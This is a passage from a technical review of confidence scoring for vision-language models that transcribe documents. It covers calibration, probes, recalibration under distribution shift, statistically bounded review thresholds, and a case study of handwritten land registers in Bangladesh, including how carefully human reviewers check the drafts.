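If the model gives the last digit a probability of 0.62 for ১, 0.35 for ৯ and 0.03 for everything else combined, the entropy is about 1.1 bits, compared with 0.08 for the first digit. In *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, Kaltchenko (2025) averaged entropy over short stretches of GPT-4o's transcriptions of mathematical pages and found most of the errors in the stretches where it was highest. The test used only a handful of pages, but the method is appealing because it shows a reviewer where to look in a long entry.

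A Bengali digit may be more than one token, because some models split characters that are rare in their training text into bytes, the units in which computers store text. In the most common encoding, a Bengali digit takes three bytes and all ten digits share the first two, so the first token's probability would not measure confidence in a particular digit. Multiplying the three bytes' probabilities gives one score per character, which the office can combine as in the table.

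### Stated confidence and repeated readings

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with exam questions, mathematical diagrams and videos. Most models were overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.25 in the majority of tests. OpenAI's o3, which can work with the image while it reasons, did much better, with an ECE of 0.047 on one set of exam questions. Most models were also worse calibrated on problems given as images than on the same problems given as text.

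*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 text questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. An office should therefore check the scores again whenever the supplier changes the model.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on the reasoning that led to its answer. They took two small VLMs, one trained to state calibrated confidence, and hid increasing amounts of each model's written reasoning before asking how confident it was. Confidence fell slightly as they hid up to three quarters of the reasoning, then rose when they hid all of it. They also compared confidence just before and just after phrases such as "let me recheck". In the model without calibration training, confidence changed by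 at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases.

A model can get a low expected calibration error (ECE) by learning roughly how often it is right on average, but that average may be wrong for an unfamiliar kind of page. The experiments used mostly mathematical problems, so applying their results to transcription is an inference.

Another method is to have the model read the page several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count how often the readings agree. If four of five readings give ৩১১ and one gives ৩১৯, the score for ৩১১ is 0.8. If all five give ৩১১, the score is 1.0 even though the number is wrong. Five readings also allow only six scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so the office can't fine-tune its threshold.

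In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these two methods on invoices and advertising order forms with two VLMs. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.74, and agreement between five readings had one of 0.54 to 0.73. Repeated reading took five times as much computation and did worse in four of the six combinations of model and document set. Jin and colleagues attribute this to systematic errors, where the model gives the same wrong value every time. A model that changes Rahima to Rahim because Rahim is the more common name would probably make that kind of error.

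### What a closed service returns

An office using any closed service can ask the model to state its confidence or repeat a reading. Some services also return token probabilities, usually for only the few most likely tokens at each position, as GPT-4o did in Kaltchenko's test. This access is enough to get every score in the table above and to estimate entropy without overstating it.

Other services return their own scores. LandingAI, a company that sells document-reading software, gives each block of text a score between 0 and 1 and tells customers that the score is not a probability of correctness. An uncalibrated score may still rank fields well by how likely they are to be correct.

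Closed services don't give access to the model's internal calculations, so *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan P M, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) used those of a second, open model to estimate whether a closed model was right. Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash extracted the values, then a small open VLM received the page with those values and marked where each one appeared.

### When the score never changes

Token probabilities can be useless too. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B 2,000 questions about photographs and used the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence score. The average score was 0.999, but only 55.6% of the answers were right, which gives an ECE of 0.443.

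No threshold can help if every answer gets the same score. If that score is 0.999, a threshold of 0.9 passes all 2,000 answers, including 888 wrong ones, and selective accuracy stays at 55.6%. A threshold of 0.9995 passes none, so people have to check everything. Rescaling doesn't help either, because every answer would still have the same score.

On a second task, writing captions, the model again gave all its answers confidence scores above 0.9, and this time 91% were right by a lenient measure. The score therefore didn't distinguish the task the model did well from the one it did badly.

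This was question answering and captioning, not transcription. The answers to the questions were short, and Erol ran a compressed version of the model, so some of the effect may come from the set-up. The same model's token probabilities did carry some information when the questions were about text in images. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) counted how often a system made the right decision, either answering when the model was right or declining when it was wrong. On one broad set of reading tasks, the model was right about 42% of the time, so declining every question would have been the right decision 58% of the time. Answering only when the token probability passed a threshold raised that to 66.5%. An office should plot the confidence scores from its own test pages before it accepts or rejects a model.

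*Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) shows how much models differ on documents. It introduces ConfBench, a test released in August 2026. Most existing test documents are clean, so models make too few errors on them to judge whether their confidence scores are reliable. The researchers therefore applied 20 kinds of artificial damage to a varied set of documents, producing 1,346 damaged versions and more than 70,000 field evaluations. They tested four closed and three open vision-language models, using both the confidence each model stated and its token probabilities.

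Models ranged from almost perfectly calibrated to severely overconfident. Within Anthropic's Claude family, the more capable models gave better confidence scores, but across families, parameter count was a poor predictor of how good the scores were. Giving a model the OCR text as well as the image made its confidence scores more accurate.

Among the token scores in ConfBench, the first token's probability consistently did better than the mean probability across tokens, although it didn't reveal the error in the plot-number example. It may do well when the main doubt is which value on the page to copy, because the first character largely settles that choice. But it can't reflect doubt about a faint digit at the end, so an office reading handwritten numbers should also test the lowest token probability.

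ConfBench is good evidence that confidence scores need checking for each model. It is weaker evidence about how any of these models would perform on Odia or Urdu, because it varies the damage to a page but not the script.

### Probes on internal activations

Between receiving the image and producing text, a model computes many numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. Training one requires an open model and a set of answers that people have marked right or wrong.

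Yao and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of two open models and combined the votes of the five best probes. The table shows how often each method correctly decided whether to answer, averaged over four sets of questions about text in images and video.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | Gemma 3 12B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on activations | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| A VLM trained to judge the answers | 72.2 | 66.7 |
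| Token probability | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Agreement between five readings | 64.6 | 71.4 |
| Stated confidence | 60.4 | 45.5 |

The researchers report an average improvement of 7.6% over the best alternatives. For each model, the lead over the best alternative is smaller, at 2.8 percentage points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. On three of the four sets, the most useful layers were in the middle of the network. Training a model to follow instructions mostly changes its last layers, which may be why confidence information is weaker there.

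Probes trained on one kind of material often failed on another. Qwen's probes made the right decision 76.3% of the time on charts, maps and web pages after training on similar images. On the other three sets, the same probes averaged 53.7%, compared with 68.0% for repeated readings. They scored 50.1% on the broad set of reading tasks, which is worse than declining every question. Probes trained on that broad set did better elsewhere, at 66.8%, and beat repeated readings by a few points. An office using a probe should therefore train it on as many kinds of page as it can.

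### Combining signals

A model may give a misread, blurred digit as high a confidence score as a clear one, so it helps to measure the page as well. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) does this with a system called ExtractConf, in which GPT-4o reads each invoice twice under different instructions. One prompt asks for specific fields, which can lead the model to supply a value even if the field is blank. The other asks for whatever values stand out on the page, which makes the model more likely to miss small print. A value is more likely to be wrong when the two readings differ.

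ExtractConf combines token probabilities, the sharpness of the image around the value, and an OCR engine's confidence in the text there. A classifier trained on 1,072 labelled fields weighs 40 such measurements. Kumar tested it on 267 other fields, 73% of which had been extracted correctly.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Mean token log-probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement between five readings | 0.744 |
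| Classifier using token probabilities and entropy | 0.880 |
| Classifier using OCR signals | 0.896 |
| Classifier using everything | 0.928 |

Much of the improvement came from making better use of token probabilities. Their mean alone reached 0.705, while a classifier that also used the lowest values, spread and entropy from both readings reached 0.880.

Kumar also reports 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage, which can't be right. At 80% coverage, 212 of 214 fields would have to be correct, but only about 196 of all 267 test fields were. Even a perfect ranking could reach only about 92%. The abstract gives 99.1% as the accuracy in the highest confidence band, which is possible if that band covers less than 80% of the fields. The AUROC figures don't depend on this claim, but they come from one model and a small set of English invoices.

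Jin and colleagues got similar results by combining a different set of signals. Their system compares the VLM's value with OCR text, checks whether the value sits where that field normally appears on similar past documents, applies rules such as net plus tax equals gross, and checks whether a second VLM agrees. AUROC rose to between 0.91 and 0.997. With a target of at most 10% errors among accepted fields, the system could approve 49% to 72% of fields automatically, compared with 0.1% to 7.0% using the VLM's own signals.

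The position check was among the most useful parts, but it depends on having similar pages on file. When a form has no close match, the system lowers its confidence score and sends more fields to people to check. This is safe, but it saves little work on a new archive.

The OCR signals have a similar limit because they need an engine that can read the script, which rules out EasyOCR for handwritten Bengali. But software can measure image sharpness without reading the text.

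### Why rescaling fails on new pages

Rescaling corrects scores that are too high or too low. The office takes labelled pages, finds out how often fields with a given score were right, and replaces the score with that figure:

$$g(s) = P_{\text{familiar}}(\text{right} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

Recalibration replaces a confidence score with the share of fields at that score that were read correctly. If 80% of the fields scored 0.95 were right, 0.95 becomes 0.80. For ExtractConf on invoices, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.199 to 0.034. The AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate correct fields from wrong ones, barely changed.

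The correction holds on other pages only if a score of 0.95 means the same thing there. Distribution shift, a difference between the pages a system was tuned on and those it meets in use, can break that condition even when the model ranks fields as well as before. Bayes' rule shows how:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid s)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{right})}{P(s \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

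Suppose a model reads 90% of fields correctly on familiar pages, which is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% of the fields with a rescaled score of 95% are correct, or 19 to 1. On older pages, it reads only 60% of fields correctly, or 1.5 to 1, so the overall odds are six times lower. If correct and incorrect fields each get the same spread of scores as before, the odds for fields scored at 95% also fall by a factor of six, to about 3.2 to 1, which means only 76% of them are correct.

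An office can correct for this kind of shift with a modest number of labels, because only the overall accuracy has changed. ExtractConf's transfer to shop receipts was fairly close to this case. Without retraining, its AUROC was 0.858, somewhat lower than on invoices, and its ECE was 0.237. Rescaling cut the ECE to 0.025. Kumar calls this zero-shot recalibration, but the rescaling used labelled receipts.

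The problem is harder when the scores stop separating right fields from wrong ones. Harikrishnan P M and colleagues trained their confidence model on about 75,000 fields from invoices and other business documents. They tested it on similar documents and on two kinds of form absent from the training data: notices of large shareholdings and registrations of foreign agents. The table covers their score for whether the extracted value was right.

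| | Familiar documents | Shareholding notices | Foreign-agent forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values extracted correctly | 60% | 77% | 86% |
| AUROC | 0.940 | 0.611 | 0.783 |
| ECE | 0.031 | 0.193 | 0.354 |
| Fields scored 0.9 or higher | 45% | 34% | 16% |
| Accuracy of those fields | 94.5% | 81.9% | 97.7% |

Gemini extracted values more accurately from the new forms than from the familiar ones, but its confidence scores were less reliable. Good accuracy on new pages therefore doesn't show that the scores still work there.

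The same threshold of 0.9 also failed in opposite ways on two types of document. On the shareholding notices, 18% of the fields that scored 0.9 or higher were wrong. On the foreign-agent forms, nearly all such fields were right, but people would have had to check the 84% of fields that scored below 0.9.

The activations still held useful information about the new forms. The clearest evidence comes from the researchers' other score, which estimates whether the small VLM marked the right place on the page. In one test, a simple classifier trained on familiar documents did no better than chance on new ones (AUROC 0.493), while the same kind of classifier trained on labels from the new forms reached 0.911. The pattern that distinguishes right from wrong had changed, and rescaling can't recover it because it uses only the final score.

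Continuing the training on about 120 labelled fields from the new forms raised the AUROC for marking the right place from 0.641 to 0.905 on the shareholding notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the foreign-agent forms. The reported gains are for location only, so it would be unwise to expect the same for the values themselves.

Before any such labelling, the best confidence score for location on new forms combined token probabilities with an OCR check of the marked spot, without using activations. That check is easy to run on printed English, but an office working with a script that OCR engines read badly would lose the signal that stayed most reliable on new forms.

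### From English to Chinese

These tests used English forms, so they show what happens when the layout changes but the language doesn't. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares confidence scores across languages. One of its test sets poses the same kinds of task about financial documents in English and Chinese. Five open VLMs averaged 44.8% accuracy on the English tasks and 34.5% on the Chinese ones.

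One confidence score, P(True), is the probability a model gives the token "True" when asked whether its answer is true. With the answers of all five models pooled, the score's AUROC rose from 0.737 in English to 0.774 in Chinese, but within four of the five models it fell. Pooling hid this drop because it compares right answers from strong models with wrong answers from weak ones. One model was right on only 6.9% of the Chinese questions. If such a model also gives low scores, its many wrong answers are easy to rank below another model's right ones, which doesn't help an office that uses only one model.

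Khanmohammadi and colleagues' results suggest that when an office can set the threshold from labelled pages, how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones matters more than its calibration. They argue that deferral depends mainly on calibration, since a fixed threshold of 0.8 is safe only if answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. But P(True), which was badly calibrated in Chinese, could pass 43.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's Chinese answers with the best possible threshold while keeping errors to 20%. The two best-calibrated probes could pass only 9.0% and 14.5%. With errors limited to 5%, none of the three could pass any Chinese answers from any model.

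One of those probes, BICR, learns by comparing the model's activations for the real image with its activations for a blank one. The researchers replaced each image with a random one and selected the questions where the first token of the answer didn't change, a sign that the model was ignoring the image. In Chinese, 27% of those answers were right. BICR's average confidence in them was 0.48, which is too high but much closer to the actual accuracy than the 0.90 the models gave when asked to rate their own answers. A similar probe might help find names that a model has guessed, though the researchers didn't test BICR on transcription.

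The comparison is limited evidence about scripts because the tasks include calculation and financial knowledge as well as reading, and Chinese has far more training data than Bengali or Amharic. But across all the study's models and test sets, the best available AUROC tended to be lower where accuracy was lower, with a correlation of 0.68. If that pattern holds for documents in low-resource scripts, confidence scores will be least dependable where models make the most errors, which is where the office most needs them.

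### Checking a score on the office's own pages

For Indic, Arabic-based and African scripts, these conclusions are mostly inferred from English forms, artificially damaged pages and the Chinese comparison. Munim and colleagues provide direct evidence only for the lowest token probability on handwritten Bengali digits. For any other script, it is safest to assume that a score needs testing from scratch.

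An office can test its confidence scores before unfamiliar pages arrive by fitting the rescaling on some of its villages and calculating the AUROC and ECE on the others, then repeating this with periods, types of form and scripts. If the AUROC holds up but the ECE rises, relabelling a modest sample from each new group should be enough. If the AUROC falls towards 0.5, the office needs a different signal or a confidence model retrained on labels from that group. Until it has one, people should check every field on that group's pages.

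Each AUROC and ECE figure should cover one model and one kind of field. Pooling names with plot numbers can mislead, because a confidence score that only separates easy fields from hard ones will appear to find errors. Pooling strong models with weak ones can mislead in the same way.

The number of errors in the sample matters more than the number of fields. With 380 correct fields and 20 wrong ones, a measured AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. With 114 correct and 6 wrong, the margin is about 0.14, too wide to tell a good score from a mediocre one. The 120 fields that worked well for Harikrishnan P M and colleagues would have included roughly 35 to 50 errors, because the small VLM often marked the wrong place. An office whose model gets 5% of fields wrong would have to label 700 to 1,000 fields to find that many errors.

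## Setting a threshold for human review: handwritten land registers in Bangladesh

An office with a confidence score that ranks errors well still has to choose a threshold and decide how carefully staff should check the pages on each side of it. Munim and colleagues had to make both decisions for a system now in government use in Bangladesh. It reads khatians, the handwritten registers of who owns which plot. Khatians contain personal data and may not leave government offices, so operators have typed them up page by page. With the new system, a model drafts each record and a person checks the draft against the scan.

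### A small model inside the office

The model is a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Without extra training, it scores only 3.3% on index pages, which list a khatian's number and plots, and 23.0% on full records. Munim and colleagues trained one copy for each task, on about 130,000 pages in total. The labels were transcriptions that data-entry staff had typed during earlier work.

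The test villages were absent from training. The field score is the average of the scores for each field. A single number counts as correct only if every digit is right, a list of plots gets an F1 score, and the owners' details get 100% minus the character error rate. The last column for each task in the table shows the number of edits a reviewer would have to make, as a share of the characters needed to type the page from scratch.

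| System | Index pages: field score (%) | Index pages: characters to correct (%) | Full records: field score (%) | Full records: characters to correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 3B model | 95.0 | 2.3 | 96.8 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, two solved examples | 78.7 | 10.3 | 81.2 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no examples | 75.0 | 10.6 | 75.4 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no examples | 72.6 | 14.7 | not tested | not tested |
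| EasyOCR with a language model | 9.0 | 91.1 | 29.4 | 65.6 |

These figures come from 200 pages per task (166 for Gemini). They show the value of local training data but are weak evidence of which model is better in general, because Claude was given two solved pages and the small model was trained on tens of thousands. An office with fewer labels could still get most of the benefit, since training on 6,000 pages per task gave field scores of 93.0% and 92.5%. A model with 7 billion parameters did no better than the small one in the set-ups the researchers could run.

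Index pages have five location fields, such as the village and district, which clerks filled in inconsistently or left blank. The office already knows which register it is scanning, so the system takes these values from a catalogue instead of reading them from the page. This was one of the largest improvements, raising the share of index pages with every field right from 7.6% to 86.8%.

### How a page gets a quick check

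The system decides how much checking a page needs as follows:

1. For each field, the software records the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in the value. This is the field's confidence.
2. If every field on the page has a confidence of at least 0.99, and no validation rule has raised a warning (about a repeated plot number, for example), the page gets a quick check. The screen shows the scan next to the extracted values in enlarged type, and the reviewer can approve them by pressing a single key or open the page in the full editor.
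3. Every other page gets a full review, field by field.
4. A second person approves every record.

A single doubtful digit, such as the last one in plot 311 (probability 0.62), therefore sends the whole page to full review, even if the model is almost certain of everything else. The model writes numbers in Western digits, which avoids the problem of Bengali digits that take several tokens each.

Using the lowest token probability comes from *Arctic-TILT. Business Document Understanding at Sub-Billion Scale* (2024), which introduced a small model for business documents and found that the minimum worked better than the geometric mean. The minimum also works well on handwritten Bengali numbers. For whole index pages, Munim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.946 with the lowest token probability, 0.949 with the product, 0.927 with the mean, and 0.525, barely better than chance, with the first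 token's probability.

That last result differs from the one in *Can You Trust the Confidence?*, where the first token did better than the mean, but the two studies tested different kinds of value. In ordinary text, the first token largely determines what follows. *From Simple to Complex* (2023), a study of extracting facts about events from text, found that 87% of later tokens had a probability of at least 0.9, compared with 53% of first tokens. In a plot number, however, a first digit of 3 gives almost no information about the next one.

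If errors fall equally often on each digit of a three-digit number, and a low probability indicates an error only in its own digit, the first token's probability would identify a third of the errors and rank the rest no better than chance. Its AUROC would then be roughly 0.67 (⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.5). The measured AUROC for the first token on index pages was 0.60 for the khatian number and 0.64 for the plot list. For the khatian number in full records, it was much higher, at 0.885, for reasons the study doesn't explain, but the lowest token probability still had a higher AUROC, at 0.969.

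### Choosing between workload and error

The test set had 5,122 index pages from 15 villages. At a threshold of 0.99, 2,702 pages (52.8%) passed and went to the quick check. Of these, 19 contained an error, giving a selective accuracy of 99.3%. The remaining pages went to full review, including 97.2% of all pages with an error. By these figures, more than a quarter of the pages in full review contained an error, compared with one in 142 in the quick check.

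Munim and colleagues also report what other thresholds would have done. The last column below converts their percentages into wrong pages per 10,000.

| Threshold | Pages passed (%) | Passed pages fully right (%) | Wrong pages sent to full review (%) | Villages where under 99% of passed pages are right | Wrong pages passed, per 10,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 73.0 | 98.6 | 92.0 | 7 of 15 | about 105 |
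| 0.98 | 62.7 | 99.0 | 95.4 | 7 of 15 | about 60 |
| 0.99 | 52.8 | 99.3 | 97.2 | 5 of 15 | 37 |
| 0.995 | 40.5 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 3 of 15 | about 13 |
| 0.999 | 12.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 1 of 15 | about 1 |

Each increase in the threshold requires more extra reviews per additional wrong page reviewed than the one before. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 adds 1,230 full reviews per 10,000 pages, and about 24 of those are of wrong pages, or roughly one in 50. Raising it again to 0.999 takes more than 200 extra reviews for each additional wrong page.

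Whether that takes much extra time depends on how much longer a full review takes than a quick check. The study's timing test helps to answer this. Four operators worked on 30 pages for each task. Each typed half of the pages from the scan and checked drafts of the other half, so two people typed every page and the other two checked it. The table shows how many times faster checking was than typing, with 95% intervals in brackets.

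| Pages | Index pages | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0 (2.6–3.5) | 2.9 (2.5–3.3) |
| Quick check | 3.3 (2.8–3.9) | 4.7 (3.9–5.7) |
| Full review | 2.9 (2.4–3.4) | 1.9 (1.6–2.4) |

On index pages, nearly all of the time saved comes from having a draft, and doing a quick check instead of a full review saves little more. If all index pages take equally long to type, those 1,230 extra full reviews would add about as much time as typing 50 pages. Even at the least favourable ends of the two intervals, they would add about as much time as typing 200 pages, whereas checking all 10,000 pages would take about as long as typing 3,300. So there is a good case for a stricter threshold than 0.99 on index pages, at least until a larger timing study shows a bigger gap between quick checks and full reviews.

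The gap is much wider on full records, but few of them pass, because entries of owners' details are so long that at least one token nearly always falls below 0.99. Only 0.6% of these entries pass, so nearly every record gets a full review, in which staff check the names against national identity records. On the number fields alone, 51.1% of records pass, and 98.9% of those are right. A separate, lower threshold for owners' details would let only a few more through, because the model gets every character right in only 31.3% of these entries.

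### The 99% target in each village

Selective accuracy was 99.3% overall but varied by village. All the passed pages were right in 7 of the 15 villages. Selective accuracy was between 99.2% and 99.8% in 3 others, and between 96.0% and 98.9% in the remaining 5. The share of pages that passed ranged from 16.7% in one village to 87.6% in another.

Some of this variation is due to chance. Three of the five villages below 99% had fewer than 60 passed pages, and a single error puts a village with 50 passed pages at 98%. If the true error rate were 0.7% everywhere, about 30% of villages that size would have at least one error. But with so few pages, an office can't tell whether a village's errors are due to chance or to a clerk whose 3s look like 6s.

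Munim and colleagues first picked a threshold of 0.99 after looking at pages that included some test villages, which could make the result too favourable. They therefore chose again using only 14 other villages set aside for such decisions. In those 14, 0.965 was the lowest threshold at which 99% of passed pages were right. At that threshold, 70.2% of pages in the test villages passed, but only 98.7% of those were right, and the share was below 99% in 7 villages.

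A threshold that only just keeps errors within the limit on the labelled pages will often exceed it on new ones, because its success on the labelled pages was partly luck. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports simulations in which thresholds chosen this way, using 200 labelled cases and a 5% error limit, exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials.

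### A statistical bound on the error

A threshold can meet the error limit on the labelled pages by chance, so the researchers also used *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). For each candidate threshold, this method tests whether the labelled pages give strong enough evidence that the error rate among passed pages is below the limit, here 1%. Jin and colleagues used the same method to decide which fields on invoices and order forms to approve automatically.

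The evidence takes the form of a Clopper–Pearson upper limit. If a threshold passes *k* labelled pages and *x* of them are wrong, the upper limit *U* is the error rate at which so few errors would be very unlikely:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{k}{i}\,U^{i}(1-U)^{k-i} = \delta'$$

Here *δ′* is the accepted chance of being misled at one threshold. Each of the 120 thresholds tried adds another chance of being misled, so Munim and colleagues divided an overall 5% chance by 120, using the standard Bonferroni correction. They then took the lowest threshold with an upper limit of 1% or less.

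At 0.99, roughly 2,380 pages from the 14 villages passed and about 7 were wrong, an error rate of 0.3%. Its upper limit is about 0.9%, so 0.99 narrowly meets the test. The lowest threshold that meets it is 0.989. On the test villages, 0.989 passed 54.5% of pages, and 99.2% of those were right. This met the overall target, but the same number of villages, 5 of 15, fell below 99%.

The method needs many labelled pages. Even with no errors, *U* reaches 1% only when 775 pages have passed. An office that fixes a single threshold in advance needs 299 pages. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a way to test many thresholds without the correction, by starting with the strictest and stopping at the first that fails. The office must set the order before it looks at the results, and enough pages must pass the first threshold for it to have a chance of succeeding.

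The more serious problem is that the calculation assumes pages are independent and come from the same source as future pages. Pages from one village resemble each other, so 2,380 pages from 14 villages contain much less information than 2,380 independent pages would. In the test villages, 19 of the 2,702 passed pages were wrong. The same calculation there gives an upper limit of about 1.4%, and the 0.99 threshold would have failed. Both sets had over 5,000 pages before the threshold was applied, and the result depended on which villages were in the set.

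Munim and colleagues saw the same instability when they set the threshold for each test village using the other 14 villages. Only 10.9% of pages then passed the bounded threshold overall, and none passed in 7 villages.

Zhou and Wang isolated this cause in a simulation with six groups of cases. They set a limit of 10% errors and accepted a 10% chance of exceeding it. When the labelled data and the test data both included all six groups, the error rate under Clopper–Pearson thresholds never exceeded the limit in 100 trials. When they labelled three groups and tested on the other three, it exceeded the limit in 27 trials. Using the strictest threshold that any labelled group needed reduced this to 1 trial, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%.

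A guarantee for new villages would have to be based on the number of villages tested. Even if all 14 had met the target, the same kind of limit, at 95% confidence, would allow for up to 19% of all villages missing it. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 villages without a failure. The guarantee would also assume that villages are independent, so it would be weakened further if one clerk had written the registers of several.

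The bound is worth using because it protects against a lucky sample of labelled pages, but it may not hold in the next village. The researchers recommend starting with a stricter threshold in each new village and auditing the pages that got a quick check.

### Whether reviewers keep looking

These error rates describe the draft before anyone checks it. Whether the 19 wrong pages would have ended up in the land records depends on whether the two people who look at each one catch the errors.

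In the timing study, checking the model's drafts was no less accurate than typing pages from scratch. On index pages, every field matched the reference in 59 of 60 checked drafts and 56 of 60 typed pages. On full records the counts were 37 and 14, both low because the owners' details had to match in every character. The gap on full records may overstate the advantage of checking drafts, because the model was trained on transcriptions from the same project as the reference. Its drafts probably follow the same spacing and spelling conventions as the reference, which a new typist's pages wouldn't.

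The study couldn't show how well people catch errors in a quick check because it included only 16 such index pages. At an error rate of 0.7%, the expected number of wrong pages is 0.1. Munim and colleagues also did not measure whether reviewers, after weeks of confirming correct drafts, start to accept them without looking. That would be a form of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it.

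Reviewers are likely to miss errors in the quick check because those errors are rare. People who search images miss targets more often when the targets are rare, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* explains. In the experiment that established this, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Errors in the quick check are even rarer than that. Experience doesn't remove the problem, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to drifting attention.

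Checking a few large digits against a scan is easier than finding a weapon in a suitcase. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a more similar task, in which 2,784 people checked numbers that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, even though the tables were printed and more than half of the scored items contained a mistake. The participants were online workers, not trained land-office staff, but it would still be optimistic to assume that reviewers catch more than 82% of errors in handwritten registers, when only one page in 142 is wrong.

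Beck and colleagues also found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to type the correct value themselves, and that a bonus for accuracy made no difference. The quick check similarly makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, because agreeing takes one key and disagreeing leads to the full editor. The office could remove this difference by letting the reviewer reject a page with one key and having someone else correct it.

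The second approval should help, but how much depends on whether the second person checks the pages independently. If the first reviewer missed 30% of the 19 wrong pages, about 6 would remain. A second reviewer who independently missed 30% of those would leave about 2, but one who trusted the first would leave all 6. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews one set of experiments in which having two people search together did not improve the detection of rare targets. Here the two people approve in turn instead of searching together, and nobody has tested that arrangement on these registers.

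Those experiments compared seven measures, and the only one that worked was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms, but in a land office a false alarm only leads to a full review. The office could therefore mix drafts with known errors into the quick checks, tell reviewers which ones they missed, and remove these drafts before approval. The share of these drafts that reviewers catch would also be the first real measurement of how well the quick check works.

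For the audit, a clerk could type a random sample of the quick-checked pages without seeing the drafts, and software could list the differences. Typing every page this way would be too slow, but it is more reliable than checking by eye. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) planted errors in data sheets and asked 412 students to find them. Typing the data a second time and comparing the two versions was substantially more accurate than visual checking.

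Reviewers should also check the draft against the scan rather than the model's explanation of it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check answers that an AI had extracted from articles. Of these answers, 30% were wrong. People who saw an AI's explanation of the answer were less likely to notice errors than those who had the article. People who saw only the most relevant passages judged about as accurately as those with the full text and worked faster, so an enlarged image of the relevant part of the page may help reviewers.

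### One district, unchecked labels

All the pages come from one district, so the results don't show how well the model or the 0.99 threshold would work elsewhere. On 24 November 2026, the Bangladeshi broadcaster Ekushey TV reported an agreement between the land ministry and the United Nations Development Programme to digitise about 85.2 million land records in 61 districts. The report doesn't connect that project with this system, but if 37 wrong pages per 10,000 reached a quick check there too, the total would be about 315,000.

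The labels are another weak point because nobody measured how often the earlier typists were wrong. Hasan and colleagues, by contrast, had a lawyer review every transcription in their much smaller set of khatians. Some of the 19 pages counted as wrong may reflect the typist's mistake rather than the model's. Mistakes that the model shares with the typists are harder to find. If typists often misread a certain digit, the model may have learned to misread it too, and the page would count as correct. Someone could check the 19 pages against the scans in an afternoon. To find the shared mistakes, people who see neither the label nor the draft would have to transcribe a few hundred passed pages again.

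Munim and colleagues work for AI Geolab Ltd and are evaluating a system they built. They report results that count against it, including the villages below 99% and their early look at the test pages, which makes their other results easier to believe. But the data owner does not allow them to publish the records or any usage statistics, so nobody outside can yet tell how the system performs in daily work. They offer authorised parties access to the model and the 200-page samples on a secure machine, which would allow an outside check of the field scores. The samples are too small to test the threshold, though, because only about one page in 270 is both wrong and passed.

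## Checking whom the threshold protects

A model can meet an error target for a whole archive while doing much worse on one group of pages. In a hypothetical example, an office applies one threshold to 9,000 pages in a script the model reads well (group A) and 1,000 pages in a script it reads less well (group B).

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
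| Right before deferral | 95% | 85% | 94% |
| Pages that pass | 5,400 (60%) | 300 (30%) | 5,700 (57%) |
| Passed pages that are right | 99.5% | 95% | 99.3% |
| Wrong pages that pass | 27 | 15 | 42 |
| Pages that wait for review | 3,600 (40%) | 700 (70%) | 4,300 (43%) |

Selective accuracy is 99.3% overall, but one in 20 of group B's passed pages is wrong, compared with one in 200 of group A's. Far more of group B's pages also have to wait.

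Deferral raised group B's accuracy from 85% to 95%, but it helped group A more. A page in group B was three times as likely to be wrong as a page in group A before deferral, and ten times as likely among the pages that passed.

### One threshold, several groups

Jones and colleagues looked for this pattern in five sets of images and text where models tend to rely on a cue that usually goes with the right answer, such as the water behind a duck. They grouped the cases by answer and cue, then tracked each group's selective accuracy as the threshold rose. The "worst group" is the one with the lowest accuracy before any deferral.

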